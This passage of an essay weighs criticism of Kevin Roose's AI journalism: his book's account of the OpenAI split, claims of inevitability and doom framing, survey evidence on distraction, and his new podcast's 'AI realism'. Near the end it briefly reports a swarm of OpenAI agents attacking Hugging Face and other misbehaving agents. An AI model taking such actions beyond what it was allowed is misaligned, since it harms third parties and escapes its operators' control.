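Roose also reported how Amodei came to distrust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. During the private test of GPT-3, an early language model, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Altman sent one, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. In December 2020 Amodei and six colleagues announced at a staff meeting that they were leaving. OpenAI removed them from the video call, cancelled their accounts and locked their laptops. 量子位 recounts that the seven had by then been using a secret chat group to discuss which researchers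 to take with them, where to find money and how many chips they would need, and that they called the negotiations "The Divorce".

The excerpt is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Roose trades gentle coverage for interviews. A reporter who softened his stories to keep his access to OpenAI would not have published the Countries Plan. The excerpt also includes unflattering details about Amodei. He was planning a rival company while OpenAI still employed him, and one person who had spoken with him at the time described his outbursts of temper as the only thing that restrained Altman.

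The story is weaker evidence that Roose is even-handed between the labs. Rival companies have an incentive to give reporters damaging stories about each other, so a story that hurts OpenAI may please Anthropic. Amodei comes across as principled in this one, and his own email supports that portrayal. However, Roose had five sources for the plan, printed OpenAI's denial and included details that Amodei would probably have preferred to keep private.

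Roose notes on his website that the book received starred reviews from Publishers Weekly and Kirkus. Kirkus Reviews' *The AGI Chronicles* calls it a record of "the strangest decade in our history". A starred review recommends a book but does not settle whether Roose kept enough distance from his sources. The publisher selected the advance praise on NetGalley from the biographer Walter Isaacson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. NPR featured the book in November in *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), but NPR also distributes Roose's podcast.

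Admirers value the book most for its portraits of executives. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, used it to explain to Axios's business readers what motivates the heads of the three labs. David Pierce of The Verge, whom the publisher quotes, thinks Roose found the most important story in AI, how a few executives and their relationships "came to determine the future of everything". Marx would probably reply that this is the insiders' own account of what matters. A reporter can describe all of these men unflatteringly and still agree with them that AGI is the prize and that the race between their companies is the main story. To find out whether he is right to agree, he would have to check the labs' claims about their technology with people who do not work for them, not just report on the executives' feuds.

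## Whether he treats AI as inevitable and neglects present harms

Roose's critics often combine two complaints. The first, about inevitability framing, is that he writes about powerful AI as if its arrival were settled, so that readers can only prepare for it. The second, about doom framing, is that talk of superhuman machines and extinction draws attention away from the people AI is already hurting. Neither complaint depends on the other. People campaign to halt AI development because they fear a catastrophe and think someone could still prevent it, and a reporter can treat automation as unstoppable while writing every week about the workers it displaces.

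### Whether people still have a choice

The best evidence that Roose treats AI as inevitable is his March 2025 column on AGI. He acknowledged that progress might stall, but the measures he recommended would help a country live with AGI, and none would determine whether anyone builds it.

That same month, Roose posted about the "social penalty" for taking AGI seriously, which prompted Read to write an essay on what he called the backlash to the AI backlash. In Read's account, hype dominated most of 2023, and hostility followed when the promised transformation didn't arrive and many AI products turned out to be bad. By early 2025, Newton, the statistician Nate Silver and the Times columnist Ezra Klein were scolding the doubters. Read thought their real target was a dismissive mood on social media, and that they had largely overlooked the more rigorous critics.

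Read objected to the term "AGI" mainly because people who use it treat a gradual change as a single coming event, before which everyone must "urgently and at all costs prepare" and after which nobody is in control. He argued that AI is already changing work and institutions, gradually and unevenly, and that existing laws and organisations shape what it does. Read also distrusted the insiders who predicted when AGI would arrive. Roose had written a few months earlier that people at parties were asking him whether he was "feeling the AGI", and Read replied that insiders had been whispering such things for years.

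Read wrote that there was growing evidence of a slowdown in AI progress, but results since then have shown the opposite. His point about the single deadline still holds, because hospitals, schools and offices will adopt even a very capable model at different times, and somebody has to set the terms.

Bender makes a similar point about the phrase "left behind", which people use to hurry one another along. She told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that people often asked her whether students who avoid AI will be left behind, and that she responds by asking where everybody is going. The metaphor implies that the others are running towards a better future, which she doesn't see.

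Merchant bases his version of the criticism on the history of the Luddites, which he summed up for Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) as "questioning who machinery serves". In *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview with Hendrix (2023), he said the Luddites were fighting the factory system, which put workers under managers and changed how they lived, and not necessarily the machines. The business writer Andrew Ure predicted at the time that factories would soon run themselves and turn out endless goods. Goods did become much cheaper, but Merchant pointed out that for decades machinery also crushed child labourers who had no legal protection. He thinks the people who introduce a new technology have unusual freedom to decide how everyone else will work, so people should argue with them early. A columnist who describes the outcome as settled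 discourages that argument when it could do the most good.

By July 2026, Merchant had interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. On a podcast episode, he and Bateman discussed his view that bosses were using AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise these workers (Bateman and Merchant, 2026).

In Roose's defense, the Luddites lost, and a columnist who expects the owners to win again may reasonably think he helps readers most by telling them what is coming.

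### Fear as a sales pitch

Merchant objected to doom framing before his quarrel with *Hard Fork*. As the Los Angeles Times' technology columnist, he published *Afraid of AI?* (2023) six weeks after the Sydney conversation. Among the signs of a panic, he listed a "Times columnist" whose talks with Bing had left him afraid for humanity. Merchant did not name the columnist, but the description fits Roose.

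Merchant asked why Sam Altman would keep telling the public that he was a little scared of a product he was selling. He argued that frightening claims make people curious to try the product and also influence managers, who were likely to matter more to OpenAI's income than individual subscribers. Merchant relied on the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared falling behind competitors, whether or not the machines were useful. He counted OpenAI's own research among such claims. The company had co-written a paper estimating that about 19 per cent of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models, and the media scholar Dan Greene remarked, "You use the new tool to tell its own fortune."

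Merchant argued that worry about an all-powerful AGI tended to distract from more immediate problems such as biased results, misinformation, and the falling value of work by artists, copywriters and programmers. He added that a company truly afraid of its product would not attach it to a search engine.

Hendrix objected to Merchant that OpenAI had published papers on the dangers of its technology, while social media companies had discussed theirs only after years of subpoenas. Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit, but asked why it made its most apocalyptic claims just as it stood to make the most money. He also admitted that he did not know how deliberate the strategy was.

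Merchant shows that fear can be good for business. That doesn't make the fear false or the executives insincere, and he names no customer who bought OpenAI's software because of it. His theory also fits the Sydney column badly, because Roose told millions of readers that Microsoft's new chatbot was unfit for contact with people, which was unlikely to help sell it. Merchant has since conceded that such fear might help the companies' opponents.

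### The critics' programme

Merchant writes in Blood in the Machine's *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against* that a *Hard Fork* producer asked him in July 2025 for a short critique of the show. People often criticised the hosts for their "bullish" coverage of AI, and the hosts were to address some of these concerns on air. Merchant had already urged both hosts to interview more critics. Roose joked that he would do it only if he could brand Merchant with the words "FEEL THE AGI". Merchant accepted, provided he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT".

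The result was the second half of Hard Fork's *Trump Fights ‘Woke’ A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* (2025), released on 25 July. The hosts asked whether they hyped AI too much and whether they downplayed its potential harms. Besides Merchant, the contributors were Read; Alison Gopnik, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley; Claire Leibowicz, head of AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI; and Ross Douthat, a Times opinion columnist and colleague of Roose's. Bender and Marcus did not take part. Marcus's absence mattered more, because in March he had made the most specific complaint about the programme, over its interview with Dario Amodei.

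The hosts' response to their critics did not persuade Max Long, a listener. Long (2025), in *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, says he started listening in late 2023 and learned a lot from the interviews with AI executives. By his account, the critics described a drift towards promoting AI and a confidence that AGI was imminent and would be good for humanity. He thought the two hosts dismissed the criticisms and explained why their approach was right, accepting almost none of them. He found it telling that they had put the critics into a single segment, and wrote in October that most of the points had not come up again.

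The format supports part of Long's complaint. The producers played voice notes, so the people who recorded them could not ask a follow-up question when a host's answer missed the point. Still, the hosts broadcast an attack on their own work, and Merchant, one of their sharpest critics, took part.

They also gave time to people who doubt that AI will transform everything quickly. Some months before the critics' programme, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, had appeared on the Hard Fork episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*. In June 2026, Hard Fork (2026) put his co-author Sayash Kapoor on stage with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kapoor expects AI to spread through society like other technologies, while Kokotajlo expects an unprecedented acceleration very soon. Regular listeners would therefore have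 heard that the future Roose expects is disputed.

### Whether fear of the future crowds out the present

The Markup's *apocalypse not* (2024) makes the distraction argument most plainly. Its examples are a scoring system for subsidised housing in Los Angeles, software in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out, and tools that claim to detect plagiarism. The writer says such systems were already hurting people while powerful figures in technology argued about the end of the world and asked everyone else to focus on a fantasy.

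*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separately considers several claims that must all be true for the argument to hold. One is that talk of extinction causes extra hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. Another is that this hype draws attention away from current harms, but companies have shown strong concern about harms that could damage their brands.

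Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on readers directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, which makes the test unusually close to Roose's case.

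Participants then rated different AI risks. The headlines about extinction raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group thought AI was more likely to cause than a catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran, that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers stop caring about deepfakes or jobs.

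The Zurich experiments cannot show what newspapers choose to cover. A participant can call both kinds of risk serious without having to choose between them, but an editor who sends a reporter to spend a month inside Anthropic has one fewer reporter to look into housing software. Seeing five headlines once is also a poor substitute for reading years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction, saying that the Zurich result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

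### What Roose covers

Judging whether Roose himself neglects present harms requires looking at his output. One podcast directory labels by subject 19 episodes from the feed of The New York Times' *Hard Fork* between December 2025 and July 2026, 17 of them excluding two from other Times podcasts. These episodes are not a random sample, and their titles and labels show only which subjects the hosts raised, not how well they covered them.

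Four of the 17 dealt with jobs, counting an interview with the politician Andrew Yang about universal basic income. One covered the scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. One discussed teenagers' safety online, but in connection with bans on social media. No label mentions children and chatbots. At least four episodes concerned AI and the military, while one had existential risk among its labels.

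Earlier episodes follow the same pattern. In spring 2024 The New York Times listed a programme with segments called "AI at Your Jobs" and "Deepfake High School". A week before the critics' programme, Hard Fork covered Grok's antisemitic posts and a companion chatbot that engaged in sexually explicit role-play.

The podcast has a gap in its coverage of children and chatbots, but Roose covered the subject in his Times column. In October 2024 he reported on a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and on the case the boy's mother brought against the company.

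The charge that he ignores present harms is therefore wrong. Merchant's underlying complaint, about whose side of the story people hear, is harder to test from titles. None of the 17 titles suggests an interview with somebody who lost work to AI, but a title is more likely to name Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, than a laid-off copywriter.

### "AI realism"

Roose and Newton set out their approach, AI realism, when they launched *Machine Gods* in October 2026. It means taking the technology seriously without assuming that everyone is doomed, according to NPR's promotional email, as reported by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The hosts also promised to look at what AI companies do and not just at what they say. In a longer statement on Platformer, they wrote that they don't agree on everything but share this approach, and that the news media could use more of it.

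Roose and Newton placed themselves between sceptics such as Marcus and Bender and the accelerationists, who want the government to develop and spread AI as fast as possible. The accelerationists are "represented loudest by the Andreessen Horowitz wing of the Republican Party", a reference to the venture capital firm. According to Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the hosts said that both camps reflect self-interest. Investors stand to gain from loose rules. Sceptics may have books to sell or reputations to protect, but so do Roose and Newton, who now also have a company that depends on advertising, live events and charitable funders. The hosts say the funders will not influence what they publish.

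The statement answers both complaints in this debate. It says that "nothing is inevitable" and predicts neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia some boosters promise. That is a clearer position than Roose took in March 2025. It also names present harms, most of them in line with Merchant's concerns: job loss, chatbots that may harm children, deepfakes, and data centres built in people's neighbourhoods with little chance for the public to object.

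They also claimed to have "always resisted being doomer journalists" and argued that reporting which leaves room only for panic makes people feel hopeless. "Always" is too strong for Roose, who wrote the Sydney column and filled an article with the dread of Anthropic's staff. But his delight in a lunch-box app shows that he isn't a doomer journalist, if that means one who never asks what could go right.

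Events have also made it harder to separate catastrophic risks from present harms. Newton and Roose promised to take catastrophic warnings from lab employees seriously, and gave as an example the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A critic could have called a story like that science fiction in 2023, but by October 2026 it was news. Misbehaving agents were a subject of the first episode of *Machine Gods*, and the hosts invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired for the second. Both are proper subjects for a show about AI, but they are stories about the labs. If nothing is inevitable, the hosts will also need to report on people outside the labs who are trying to change the outcome, such as workers bargaining over automation or residents fighting a data centre.
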